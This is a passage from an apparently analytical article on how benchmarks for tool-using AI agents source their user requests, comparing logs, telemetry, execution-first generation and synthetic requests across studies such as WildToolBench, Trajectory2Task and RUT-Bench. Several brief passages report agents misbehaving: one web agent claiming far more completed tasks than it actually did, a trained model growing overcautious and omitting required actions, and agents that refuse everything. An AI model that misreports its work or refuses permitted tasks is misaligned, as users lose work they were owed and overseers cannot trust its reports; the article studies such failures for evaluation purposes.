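Logs of real conversations are the most direct source because they record what people asked for, in their own words, and how often. But a team can collect logs only once it has an agent in use, which is the cold-start problem again, and it has to keep private details out of the test. Logs also come without correct answers, which Anthropic lists as a drawback of monitoring live systems, so someone has to work out what the agent should have done. And they leave out requests that people didn't think were worth making. For example, users who have learned that the calendar agent can't send messages will probably stop asking it to.

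Reported failures are easier to use, and each one mattered to somebody. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. However, few users report problems, and those who do are self-selected and tend to report severe ones. A test set made only of past failures is also a poor measure of how often the agent succeeds, and it can lead developers to overcorrect. Anthropic's tests of web search in its own assistant included questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple, because an agent tested only on questions that require a search may end up searching for almost everything.

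A survey can show what people want before a product exists, including things no existing tool does. But the answers may be too general to use as requests, as the answers to API-Bank's survey were. Domain experts write complete requests and know which details matter in their field, but they are often imagining other people's needs.

Language models are by far the cheapest source of user requests. Li and colleagues paid an average of $8 for each dialogue that people annotated. Two annotators had to agree on each dialogue and two more checked it, and 21.5% of the 400 commissioned were still discarded. Five cooperating ChatGPT agents produced training dialogues for 10 cents each. Both prices include the tool calls and replies, so the saving on requests alone is unknown. Building working tools can cost more than either method. Senior engineers spent 98 person-days on the 73 APIs in API-Bank. That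 expense depends on whether the tools have to run, and hardly at all on where the requests come from.

### Counting intents: EmailBench

Telemetry, the automatic collection of usage data, is a compromise between full logs and guesswork. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) used aggregate counts of the kinds of task people gave to a prototype email agent at Microsoft to guide the topics of its first scenarios. Four further batches added cases where the prototype had failed, more named users, and tests for parts of the API that had few. The final 206 scenarios fall into 16 categories, of which the largest is reading messages, with 39 scenarios, and the smallest is settings, with 8.

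Because the team added some scenarios to improve coverage, readers can't treat the size of a category as its share of use. Singh and colleagues say only that the counts influenced their choice of topics, which doesn't show that the test matches production use. Counts can show that people often schedule meetings, but not how they word their requests. The scenario's author has to decide whether people write "find an hour with legal before the board call" or give a list of names and times. The mailbox is also invented. It contains 65 synthetic messages on themes from the public emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

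The results support part of the case for starting from users. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the eight configurations tested, passed only 33.5% of scenarios, although 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an observed failure. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test that checks whether calls run, because an agent can retrieve the wrong message or stop halfway through a job without making an invalid call. Singh and colleagues ran each configuration once, and the newest model they tested, GPT-5.5, is no longer among the strongest.

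Some of the low score may come from the test itself, however. The team reviewed the scenarios and flagged 54 that needed an unavailable tool or referred to a different user from the one whose mailbox the agent had. All eight configurations did better on those 54 than on the other 152. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, passed 48.1% of the flagged scenarios and 28.3% of the rest. The graders may have rewarded honest admissions of failure or given credit for work that the agent couldn't have done. A language model was the only grader for 42.6% of the flagged scenarios, compared with 13.2% of the others. The difficulty labels are also odd, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 11.8% of the tasks labelled basic and 42.1% of the intermediate ones. When people choose requests for their topics, someone has to check afterwards that the agent has what it needs to carry out each one.

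### WildToolBench: from logs to checked answers

Yu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, made the most thorough attempt to build a tool-use test around how people behave. They began by analysing what they call a large collection of real user logs, though they don't give its size or name the product it came from. They found that users combine several simple needs in one request, leave out what they have already mentioned, and move between giving tasks, asking follow-up questions, explaining themselves and chatting.

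The team gave a language model random samples from the logs, along with the three patterns, and had it write new scenarios in the same manner. No logged conversation appears in the test, which protects the users' privacy. Yu and colleagues say this method also keeps the scenarios to the same distribution as the logs, but examples in a prompt cannot guarantee that, and the team reports no measurement of it.

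They then assembled about 1,600 public APIs and picked a suitable subset for each scenario. Five experts corrected unreasonable combinations of tools, which left 256 scenarios. For each scenario, a model playing the user wrote several candidates for an opening task and for each of three follow-ups, and experts chose and edited the best ones. A second model carried out the tasks. The experts checked every tool call, corrected mistakes and marked which calls depended on which, so that a program could later accept the calls in any valid order.

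In each round of the final review, pairs of experts checked a random fifth of the data for errors. The share of data that passed rose from 62% to 100% over these rounds. The main fault was that the invented users spoke too neatly. For example, one asked about the weather in Beijing and then, in a second complete sentence, about the weather in Shanghai. The experts changed the second question to "How about Shanghai?" Nine experts spent a month on the whole process, an average of about 114 tasks each.

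The finished test has 1,024 tasks, four per scenario. There are 256 tasks of each of four types: tasks that need one tool call, tasks that need several, tasks where the agent has to ask for a missing detail, and messages that need no tool. Here are the results, in percent, for six of the 57 models that Yu and colleagues tested.

| Model | One call | Several calls | Missing detail | No tool | All tasks | Whole sessions |
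|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 56.6 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 94.9 | 61.0 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 80.5 | 56.5 | 12.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 57.8 | 40.6 | 44.5 | 81.3 | 56.1 | 12.1 |
| xLAM-2-70B | 64.5 | 36.7 | 28.9 | 64.8 | 48.7 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 | 46.1 | 34.4 | 31.6 | 84.4 | 49.1 | 5.9 |
| Hammer2.1-1.5B | 4.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 96.1 | 25.9 | 0.0 |

The best-known result is that no model got more than 15% of sessions right. A session is a whole scenario, and it counts only if all four tasks are correct. If errors were independent, a model that got 61% of tasks right would complete

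$$0.61^4 \approx 14\%$$

of sessions, almost exactly what Gemini 2.0 Thinking achieved. The same sum gives 5.8% for GPT-5, which scored 5.9%. The very low session scores are therefore mostly the result of multiplying four moderate success rates. A model would need about 84% on single tasks to complete even half the sessions. People do have conversations in which every step matters, so a session score is a reasonable thing to report, but it makes the individual tasks look harder than they were.

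The newest of the 57 models date from 2025, so the scores are no reason to think the test is too hard for agents of late 2026.

The scores by task type are more informative than the overall scores. xLAM-2-70B, a model trained specifically for tool use, scored highest of all 57 models on tasks that need one call, so a test made only of such tasks would have ranked it first. But it requested a missing detail in only 28.9% of the cases where it should have, and it often called a tool when the user was just chatting. Hammer2.1-1.5B had the opposite fault. It did very well on messages that need no tool but on almost nothing else, as one would expect of a model that seldom calls tools.

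Yu and colleagues grade calls in a way that doesn't quite fit their emphasis on users. Superfluous calls account for nearly a third of GPT-5's failures, more than any other kind of error. Some of those calls may have done harm or wasted time, but a user who gets the right forecast after one unnecessary lookup still gets what they wanted.

### What makes the conversations hard

Yu and colleagues also compared groups of tasks to see which user habits cause trouble. They distinguished three ways users leave things out: omitting part of a request, as in "How about Shanghai?"; pointing back to something with a word like "it" or "the second one"; and relying on a detail from several turns earlier. Tasks that relied on earlier details were the hardest, and every model got fewer than half of them right. Accuracy also fell as conversations switched more often between types of task, in some cases by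 as much as 30%. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that a model tends to follow one tool call with another, even if the user has moved on to small talk.

The team describes its experiments as controlled, but the groups contain different tasks, and the team acknowledges that conversations with many switches are harder to begin with. Comparing tasks by position raises a similar problem. Gemini 2.0 Thinking got 78% of opening tasks right and 50% of fourth tasks. But an opening task has no earlier conversation to rely on, and the team wrote the later ones to leave something out. The drop might come from the length of the conversation, the omissions or both.

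Whenever an expert changed a complete question to "How about Shanghai?", Yu and colleagues had two wordings of one task with the same correct call. Running the models on both would have isolated the effect of leaving information out, but they report no such comparison. Their evidence that realistic behaviour itself lowers scores is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

### Tasks written for chosen tools

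A more serious objection is that WildToolBench took less from its users than its name suggests. The published prompts for the opening tasks give the model a list of tools and ask for five tasks that require them. The request for an ordinary task must include all the information needed for the required parameters without naming the tool, while a clarification task must leave that information out. Even the casual messages must relate loosely to the tools' theme, but not to anything the tools can do.

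A scenario begins with a situation modelled on the logs, and the tools come afterwards, but the model that writes the requests has seen the tool list and has to use it. The setting and the manner of talking come from users, but what the user wants in a given message comes largely from the tools. This particularly affects vague requests. WildToolBench defines a clarification task as one that lacks a value for a required parameter, whether the user doesn't care about it, hasn't mentioned it or hasn't decided. Somebody who wants "a quiet hotel" has left something important open, but if the booking tool has no parameter for noise, the prompt gives the model no reason to write that request.

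The proportions don't come from users either. The benchmark divides its tasks evenly into four types, and real conversations are unlikely to split that way. The paper's comparison with other benchmarks also puts hidden information and changes of instruction at 100% each in WildToolBench, although Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 80% of users followed up with further questions and might leave out or change what they had mentioned before. Concentrating difficult habits is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it means that 14.5% isn't an estimate of how often the model would get through a real conversation. The benchmark is good evidence of how these models handled the way people talk, but weaker evidence of how they would handle what people ask for.

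### Intents invented from a tool list

A builder with no logs can still ask a model to imagine what users want. But as with EnterpriseSynth, a pipeline that uses the word "intent" doesn't necessarily start with the user. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 580 scenarios for *Guardian Agent Bench* to find out where agents fail and whether automatic checks on their tool calls help. The first stage of their pipeline is called "User Intent Generation", and they published its prompt.

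The prompt describes the agent and all its tools. It instructs the model to review what every tool does, then consider users' needs, and finally write intents. The needs it suggests include quick lookups and creating, searching, updating, deleting and validating items. These are operations on records, whereas a customer is more likely to want a parcel found or a refund, and may not know which records that involves. Later stages work out the tools' responses and the correct calls, so the process nominally starts from intent, but the model writes the intents after reviewing the full list of tools.

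The model doesn't always stay within the list. In an example from Naik and colleagues, the customer asks for the refund status of all returned orders. One tool lists orders and can filter them by whether they are pending, shipped, delivered or cancelled, but not by whether they were returned. Another checks the return status of a single order if the agent knows its number. The pipeline produced a reference answer with four order numbers that no tool call had supplied, and validation rejected the scenario because the tools didn't support the request.

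The reference answer was wrong, but the request was a good one, because customers do ask about their refunds without knowing how a shop's software filters orders. An agent could probably have answered by listing every order and checking them one by one. Even if that failed, it could have offered to check any order the customer named. Naik and colleagues also removed scenarios with several equally valid routes, because their grader compares the agent's calls with a single expected sequence. Both rules make grading more reliable, which matters when measuring whether a safety check interferes with correct behaviour. But together they remove many requests that someone who had never seen the tool list would be likely to make.

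A builder can loosen the first restriction with almost no extra work by describing the agent to the model as users would see it, for instance as an assistant for online orders, and withholding the tool list until the model has written the intents. These intents would still be a model's guesses about what users want. Keeping the requests that have no matching tool takes more work, because somebody has to decide what a good agent would do instead for each one.

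## The case for running the tools first and writing the request afterwards

Even a perfect calendar agent scores zero on a test if the user asks for a slot on a day that is already full, or if the reference answer moves the wrong call. Supporters of execution-first generation try to prevent this by taking the answer from a real run and writing the request to match. They argue that a scenario nobody can solve is of little use, however natural its request sounds.

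### What faulty scenarios do to a score

ToolBench, a large API-driven set from 2023, had many requests that the supplied tools couldn't fulfil. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used three language models to judge whether the tools could fulfil each of ToolBench's 1,100 test requests, and kept only 765. It kept 79% of the requests for a single tool but 58% of those for several, as one would expect if some of the tools didn't belong together. These figures are approximate, because the three judges agreed with human labels on only 71 to 82% of a sample of 100.

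Other requests became impossible after they were written. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new calls to the original APIs, only 44.4% succeeded. Most of the failed calls were to APIs that were no longer available, and some lacked authorisation.

ToolBench's scoring rule hid all this. A model judged whether each task was solvable, and the agent automatically passed any task the model called unsolvable. In one run on 200 requests, the model counted 17 as solved, yet the pass rate was 50.5%. The model also judged solvability again on every run, so the number of "unsolvable" tasks among the same 200 ranged from 23 to 68.

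People who write tasks by hand make mistakes too. Yao and colleagues rechecked the τ-bench tasks that no run had solved, but reviewers later found dozens of faulty tasks, which τ-bench Verified corrects. Rechecking the tasks that every run fails is sensible, but it won't reveal a reference answer that contains the same mistake agents tend to make. *SENTINEL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents, replayed 2,572 failed attempts at 97 banking tasks from the related benchmark τ-Knowledge and compared them with the reference answers. It found tasks that no correct agent could pass, because the reference answer contradicted the bank's policy or the user's instructions, or depended on something they left open.

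Such faults matter more as agents improve. Suppose 5% of tasks have a wrong reference answer, so every good agent fails them. Those tasks account for 10% of failures when agents pass 50% of the test, and 50% of failures when agents pass 90%.

### From a run to a request

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed customer-service example of the method in *Trajectory2Task*. They object that if one model writes a task and another solves it, the solver's mistakes become part of the reference answer. Their pipeline therefore starts by running the tools in τ²-bench's online shop.

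1. A program picks a customer from the shop's database, an earlier run to serve as an example, and 12 tools. It picks the tools by a random walk on a graph that links each tool to those that can use its output.
2. A language model, the explorer, calls the tools one at a time for up to 20 steps. The calls really run, so later ones can use the order numbers and prices that earlier ones returned.
3. A filter drops any run that didn't change the database, hand the customer to a human or produce information the customer needs to hear. Of 1,000 runs, 912 remained.
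4. A model reads the run and writes the customer's side of it: why they are calling, what they know and what they can't remember. The request has to lead an agent to the same actions and account for every change to the database.
5. A model scores the result from 1 to 10 on realism, on whether the run does everything the request needs without unwanted changes, and on whether the two match.

In one example, the explorer looked up a customer by email, cancelled her pending order, browsed some products and changed her address. The resulting request was to cancel the order because she no longer needed the items, and to update her address for future orders. The browsing was left out because it had no effect on the database. Her reason for cancelling was invented afterwards, since the run didn't include one. The judge gave the request 9 out of 10 for realism, and it is easy to imagine a customer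 making it, but the score doesn't measure how many customers do.

The order of work is also less strict than the name suggests. The prompt instructs the explorer to imagine a plausible "mini-scenario" before it calls any tools, such as a customer who wants to cancel one item and exchange another. A rough idea of what the user wants therefore does come first, but the model that produces it already has access to the tools.

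A successful run doesn't guarantee a good scenario, either. The pipeline turned each of the 912 runs into three candidate tasks, one for each kind of difficult user. All 2,736 candidates came from calls that had really run, but the judge accepted 1,099 of them, or 40%. According to the preprint by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did all the work in the pipeline, including the judging. One person checked a sample of 20 tasks and agreed with the judge on 16. The judge had wrongly rejected three and wrongly accepted one, but the sample is too small to show how many faulty tasks remain.

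### Vague, changeable and impossible requests

The three kinds of difficult user are an attempt to make the requests less tidy without losing the checked answer.

With an ambiguous intent, the simulated user withholds something essential, such as the order number, until the agent asks for it. With a changing intent, the user changes the request, for example from a return to an exchange, or brings up a second matter. With an infeasible intent, the user wants something that the shop's policy forbids or that its tools can't do, such as cancelling an order that has already arrived. The grader then checks that the agent took every action on a list of required actions, such as looking up the order's status, and none on a list of forbidden ones, such as trying to cancel the order.

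Wang and colleagues also ran the ambiguous tasks with a user who could volunteer the missing details, and called this the general setting. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed on a single attempt, averaged over three attempts. The Claude figures appear only in the preprint.

| Model | General | Ambiguous | Changing | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.4 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 57.1 |
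| Qwen3-235B | 77.5 | 76.7 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.1 | 73.7 | 62.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.7 | 25.9 | 48.3 | 39.7 |

Comparing the first two columns is the most informative, because the tasks are the same and only the user's behaviour differs. WildToolBench had no such comparison. Withholding a detail lowered the smallest model's score by 22 percentage points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by fewer than three. But the share of tasks that Claude passed on all three attempts fell further, from 75.5% to 67.0%, so it usually handled the missing detail but was less consistent.

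The other two columns are harder to interpret. They contain different tasks, and the infeasible ones have a different grading rule, so a lower score doesn't show that the user's behaviour caused it. The "changing" category also includes customers who simply want two things, such as cancelling one order and exchanging a water bottle from another. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better.

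Listing both required and forbidden actions proved useful when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on successful runs of tasks made in the same way. Its score on infeasible tasks rose from 34.0% to 57.6%. Out of 945 attempts, failures due only to a forbidden action fell from 267 to 55, but failures due only to a missing required action rose from 200 to 311. The model had become more cautious, sometimes excessively so. A grader that checked only for forbidden actions would have missed the rise in omissions and given full marks to an agent that did nothing.

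The trained model also improved on the original τ²-bench tasks, from 43.6% to 58.2% in the shop setting and from 20.7% to 28.7% in the airline setting, which it had not trained on. So the generated tasks seem to require some of the same skills as the original ones.

### The comparison with Toucan

Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) measure the advantage of running the tools first in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*. Their pipeline mainly produces training data, using tools for finance, research planning, supply chains and music.

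A language model first writes an abstract plan, such as "identify something, retrieve data about it, analyse the data". A search then fills each step with a real tool, for instance one that matches a company's name, one that fetches its accounts and one that calculates growth. Tool $T$ can fill a step only if

$$P_{\text{flow}}(T) \subseteq V_{\text{visible}},$$

where $P_{\text{flow}}(T)$ is the set of inputs that $T$ must get from earlier tools and $V_{\text{visible}}$ is the set of outputs available so far. The program then picks values, such as a company and a year, and runs the sequence. If every call works and a model finds the whole trace (the record of calls and results) coherent, the same model writes three questions for it. The first spells out what to do, the second leaves some of it out and the third states only a broad aim.

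Of 3,203 traces, 2,587 (80.8%) were valid. Ouajdi and colleagues report a rate of 15% for Toucan, a pipeline that generates examples directly and then filters them heavily. Each accepted trace cost $0.05 and took 30 seconds, compared with $0.12 and 114 seconds for Toucan.

The two percentages may not measure the same thing. Ouajdi and colleagues count a trace as valid before any question exists, so the 80.8% doesn't account for questions that turn out confusing or don't fit the trace. They don't define what counts as valid for Toucan, but a pipeline that begins with the question has more ways to fail. The costs are a better guide to the practical advantage. They differ by a factor of 2.4, while the validity rates differ by a factor of more than five. If the costs include failed attempts, each attempt cost about four cents in the execution-first pipeline and about two in Toucan, so the higher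 cost per attempt offset part of the gain in validity.

Ouajdi and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite score both sets of questions from 1 to 10. Their questions got 9.85 for realism and 9.89 for naturalness, compared with 9.35 and 8.02 for Toucan's. The realism gap is small, and no person checked the scores. The team also trained a small model on each dataset, but it tested each version on that dataset's own benchmark and warns against treating the results as a controlled comparison. The experiment is decent evidence that running the tools first wastes fewer attempts, but much weaker evidence that the resulting questions are more like what people ask.

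*DIVE* shows how much those two qualities can differ. It also makes training tasks, using 373 real tools and three rounds of running tools, collecting the results and deriving a question from them. Training on its tasks and on solutions from a stronger model raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on nine outside benchmarks by an average of 22 points. One of its questions asks for the title of a paper by a Stanford computer scientist whose ORCID identifier (a researcher's ID number) ends in 3426, who has exactly 260 publications cited at least ten times each, and whose citations total between 65,000 and 66,000. The question has a checked answer, but anyone who knew these details would presumably know the researcher's name.

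The citation counts will also change, and eventually nobody will match the description. A run against live data shows only that the task was solvable that day, so benchmarks that need to last, such as τ²-bench, use a fixed database.

### What a successful run leaves out

Reference calls can run without error and still be wrong, as in the earlier time-zone example. *τ-Emotion-Bench* replayed the reference calls for its generated tasks, then had people review all 580 tasks. The reviewers found 101 that needed correction. They checked things that replaying the calls can't, such as whether the request gave enough information and whether the task obeyed the policy.

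Some requests, such as the one to warn everybody about a late arrival, have no successful run. Others have a run that succeeds but finds nothing. Ouajdi and colleagues probably exclude these, since they keep a trace only if its outputs are usable. But "You have no meetings with Jane next week" is a good answer, and an agent that invents a meeting instead has made a serious mistake.

Sometimes the agent should leave the data unchanged. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on automatic checks for agent tasks, reports that 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench have a reference solution that changes nothing in the database. A pipeline that looks for runs with visible effects tends to discard such cases. The filter in *Trajectory2Task* does so unless the run ends in a handover or in something to tell the customer. These cases are also hard to grade by final state alone, because an agent that refuses for a good reason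 leaves the same database as one that gives up.

This approach is also weak on goals with several acceptable outcomes. As in τ-bench, the request must lead to a single final state, so the prompt in *Trajectory2Task* requires a "uniquely actionable" intention and rules out phrases such as "some items". The request "I'm in Paris next week, sort out my calls" would fail because Wednesday's call could reasonably move to any of several times.

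Ouajdi and colleagues write vaguer questions but keep the answer from the original trace. Their grader compares the numbers in an answer with those in the reference in order of appearance, so a correct answer that gives its figures in a different order can score zero. One trained model answered 86% of the test questions but matched only 8.25% of the numbers. The model was small and may well have got most of them wrong, but the metric treats a right figure in an unexpected place the same as a wrong one.

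Sometimes even experts can't say which outcome is right. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) is a corrected version of a benchmark in which agents build data tables. Its reviewers classed the reference values in 30 of the 2,494 columns as miscalculated, but when experts tried to establish the correct interpretation, pairs of them agreed only 57.8% of the time on average. The team deleted those columns. Running a calculation for each column would have produced a value, but nobody could have learned from it which calculation the task called for.

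### How far infeasible variants help

The infeasible tasks in *Trajectory2Task* partly answer these objections, since they test whether an agent can refuse a request. But they lose some of the method's appeal, because the recorded run can't be the reference answer for a request that should fail. A language model writes the lists of required and forbidden actions instead, and the judge's prompt even includes a warning not to use the run directly to decide whether the task is correct. The reference therefore depends on a model's reading of the shop's policy rather than a checked answer, in the cases where a wrong reference would be hardest to notice.

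*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses a more careful design, pairing each of its 96 blocked tasks for the τ²-bench shop with a feasible twin. The twin keeps the original request and data, except for renamed identifiers. A third of the blocked tasks lack an ordinary prerequisite or need an operation that the shop doesn't support. Another third require two incompatible results, and the rest contain an obstacle that the agent can discover only by looking something up. All 96 passed checks in a clean copy of the shop and an independent review. The twins help identify an agent that refuses everything, because it would do well on the blocked tasks but fail every twin.

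Both sets of impossible requests still begin with possible ones. If the calendar agent's builder did the same, they might turn a run that moves event 4417 into a request to move a meeting that has already taken place. This is a useful test, but a builder who only alters successful runs is unlikely to think of the user who wants everybody warned, because nothing in those runs resembles sending a message.

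### Building the tools to fit the request

Another way to make a request solvable is to build whatever tools it needs, without changing the request. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li et al., 2026) does this for assistants such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with files and online services. A user describes what they want to test, and a language model breaks the description into actions, objects and constraints. The system then writes a task, invents the data and scoring rules, and sets up mock services for the agent to call. If the task needs a service that isn't in the library, the system designs one, tests it and asks the user to confirm it.

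A validator checks that every part of the user's description appears in the task and its scoring. It also starts any new service to confirm that it responds. But the only check that the whole task is solvable is a single call to a language model, which is a much weaker guarantee than a successful run. The method costs only about $80 for 1,040 tasks. A builder could add the missing step by having an agent attempt each task and checking at least one success by hand.

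Li and colleagues' benchmark provides little evidence of how well this works for real needs. To build the 104-task version, they used API-driven generation, taking service names from an existing benchmark and giving the system instructions such as "Generate a medium-difficulty task using the Gmail service." They report that the generated tasks match or exceed human-written ones in quality, but a language model judged coherence and clarity without seeing the human-written tasks' grading code, which they say accounts for part of the difference. Their example that starts from a user's need is a demonstration in which someone describes a workflow and the system proposes services for it.

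Even if the method worked perfectly, it wouldn't test what a company usually wants to know about its product. Given the request to warn everybody about a late arrival, the system could build a messaging service and a good agent would pass by using it, but the real calendar agent still couldn't send the message. A mock of an existing service has a similar problem, because it may accept a date format that the real one rejects, or return tidy data where the real one returns messy data. The approach is better suited to unfinished software. A team deciding whether to add messaging to its calendar could find out in an afternoon whether an agent would use it sensibly, then run the same requests with the existing four tools to see whether the agent admits what it can't do.

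## Whether the requests resemble those of real users

Most of the methods described so far have a language model write requests from the system's own material, such as a specification, a chain of tools or the record of a run. Critics object that real users wouldn't make these requests.

A generated request can differ from a real one in its wording, completeness or frequency. "Set the time zone to Europe/Paris" uses the tool's wording. A request to move event 4417 to 15:00 on 10 December is more complete than most people's because it includes every argument. If a quarter of the requests in a calendar test concern time zones, that topic is overrepresented even if every request sounds natural. A language model can reword a request in seconds, but rewording doesn't change how many people need that task done.

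### Requests written from API documentation

ToolBench has some of the clearest examples of unnatural wording. Coca, Gaynor and colleagues (2025), in *ASPERA*, examined ToolBench's requests while building their own test for digital assistants and found that some name the API. One user wants around 5,000 random anime images "from the Random anime img API" and some profile images "from the Image Service API". People who talk to an assistant seldom know what its APIs are called. Another user, planning a family road trip, wants the sound from three YouTube videos and gives their IDs, two of which are "abc123" and "xyz456". ChatGPT presumably made these up because its instructions required a value for every parameter.

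Coca and colleagues also found that requests became less coherent as they involved more APIs, because the sampled APIs had little to do with one another. They give examples but no count. Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Matters*, used ChatGPT to check 125,000 ToolBench training examples and classed 22.1% of the requests as incoherent. The rate was 4.1% for ToolAlpaca, a similar dataset whose requests need at most two related tools. The lower rate fits the explanation about unrelated APIs, although ToolAlpaca's cleaner documentation could also account for it. However, in a sample of 50 ToolBench examples, human annotators agreed with only 62% of ChatGPT's verdicts of incoherence.

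The same check found that 20.4% of ToolBench requests lacked a necessary detail. In Iskander and colleagues' example, the user is curious about "a famous actor's career" and doesn't say which actor. A real person might also forget to give the name, but would have somebody in mind, so a missing detail doesn't necessarily make a request more realistic.

Starting from the tools doesn't have to produce requests like these. Coca and colleagues also started from documentation, with a developer guiding a language model and correcting its output. One of their requests is "Assistant, cancel the second meeting with Alice tomorrow if she declined," which names no function and sounds like something a person would say. Their functions all belong to one simulated company calendar, so they combine naturally. A simple instruction can also keep tool names out of requests. *TOUCAN* (2025), the pipeline that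 Ouajdi and colleagues used for comparison, includes such an instruction in a prompt for rewriting questions. Tool names in requests are therefore a fault of particular prompts more than of API-driven generation.

### The same tasks with less cooperative users

Users leave out their preferences as well as tool names. *Morae* (2025) analysed requests that participants made to an agent that operates websites. Of 604 automation requests, 576 were feasible. The agent reported completing 484 of these but did only 189 correctly. Each of those 189 corresponded to a single option on the page, so the agent didn't have to know what the user preferred. In other tasks, it left important fields empty or at their default values because users hadn't made their preferences clear. A generated request that supplies every argument would remove this difficulty.

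In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such behaviour lowers agents' performance when the task stays the same. Their benchmark, RUT-Bench, is API-driven. A language model builds 59 small simulated services and writes tasks for them, each with the tool calls that solve it. A program runs those calls to confirm that they work. A model then divides the calls into segments and writes what a cooperative user would say to prompt each one. A model also rewrites each conversation in six ways, for example by removing essential details or making the user rude, without changing the goal or the reference answer. Each of the 234 tasks therefore appears in seven versions, for a total of 1,638 tests.

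The table gives the average percentage of tasks that three groups of models completed.

| User's behaviour | 5 proprietary models | 7 large open models | 7 smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 42.9 | 36.4 | 16.4 |
| Wanders off to side goals | 39.3 | 31.0 | 12.6 |
| Impatient or hostile | 38.1 | 31.6 | 12.6 |
| Adds irrelevant information | 35.9 | 28.6 | 12.0 |
| Sets contradictory conditions | 33.7 | 29.1 | 11.6 |
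| Mentions options that don't exist | 31.8 | 26.5 | 11.3 |
| Leaves out essential details | 23.5 | 17.8 | 7.3 |

Missing details lowered scores by far the most. GPT-5.4's score, for example, fell from 44.0% to 24.8%. Because the tasks are matched, this is better evidence about the effect of users' behaviour than WildToolBench's comparisons between different tasks.

Some of the drop may come from the test, though. The user's turns are fixed in advance, and the evaluation procedure doesn't mention anyone who answers the agent's questions. If the user says "book me a room" and the agent sensibly asks for which night, it may never find out. In *Trajectory2Task*, where the simulated user gave the missing detail on request, withholding it at first lowered the strongest model's score by less than three percentage points. The models and tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that vague requests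 are much less of a problem when the agent can ask. The reference answer also stays the same when a request is rewritten to be contradictory, so an agent that points out the contradiction and waits for a decision may fail.

RUT-Bench also makes difficult users too common. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to look for the six behaviours in 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and it detected at least one in 22.6% of them. In the benchmark, six of every seven conversations have one. The five proprietary models averaged 35.0% overall. If 77.4% of users were cooperative and the rest were spread evenly over the six behaviours, that average would be about 41%. People chatting with a model may not behave like people giving an agent a job, so the 22.6% is only a rough guide.

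### What students asked a university chatbot

Few direct comparisons exist between generated tool-calling requests and real ones. The best measurements come from document retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model answers from what it finds. The analogy is limited because these systems don't book or change anything, but their developers similarly choose between generating test questions from the documents and collecting them from people.

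Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, collected two sets of questions for a chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology that answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships and similar matters. They generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, using Google's Gemini Notebook with its default settings. They also surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know, and obtained 322 distinct queries from 89 people.

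The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' queries 6.8. A typical generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote "Session end date?" or "Timetable?"

The two sets also covered different needs. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' queries and 8.3% of the generated ones. Another 7.5% of the students' queries were about the academic calendar, but none of the generated questions were. Thesis procedures came up five times as often in the generated questions as in the students' queries. The generated questions drew on 165 sources and the students' queries on 53. A single page, the academic calendar, answered a quarter of the students' queries that had a source.

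Only 165 of the 322 student queries had a source document. Kucia and Gawlik couldn't directly grade the other 49%, because those queries depended on personal circumstances or live data, or were too ambiguous to match to a single document. Every generated question had a source document because the generator started from one. This gap may be smaller for tool-using agents, since an agent with access to the live timetable could answer some queries that can't be answered from a fixed set of documents.

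Kucia and Gawlik then tested three search set-ups on the questions that had a source. Two searched by meaning, using different database software, and the third combined searching by meaning with keyword matching. Hit@5 is the share of questions for which the right source was among the top five results.

| Search set-up | Hit@5, generated | Hit@5, students | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning (ChromaDB) | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
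| By meaning (Qdrant) | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| By meaning and keywords (Qdrant) | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

A team that relied on the generated questions would have chosen the combined search, which took eight times as long as the fastest set-up and did no better on the students' queries. Keyword matching helped with long questions full of specific terms, but not with short ones such as "Timetable?" The three set-ups effectively tied on the students' queries, since the difference between 0.527 and 0.545 is three queries out of 165, so the argument against the combined search is the waiting time. Kucia and Gawlik's claim that the ranking inverts is too strong.

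The size of the generated set doesn't explain the drop. In 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions each, the combined search never scored below 0.824. Differences in topic don't fully explain it either. Scores were lower on the students' queries in six of the seven largest shared categories, so the way students asked mattered even within the same topic.

However, how often each page is requested has a large effect by itself. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the students' queries, as high as the best real search. On the generated questions it would score 0.233. A builder who shortened the generated questions but kept them spread evenly over the documents would still have a test very different from the students' queries.

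### Attempts to close the gap by rewriting

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, used logs from the Danish National Encyclopedia's live search system, which covers about 240,000 articles. They compared 1,000 logged queries with 1,000 that GPT-5.2 generated from the articles. They also had an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewrite each generated query twice, once as a short keyword phrase and once as a question phrased as if to a person.

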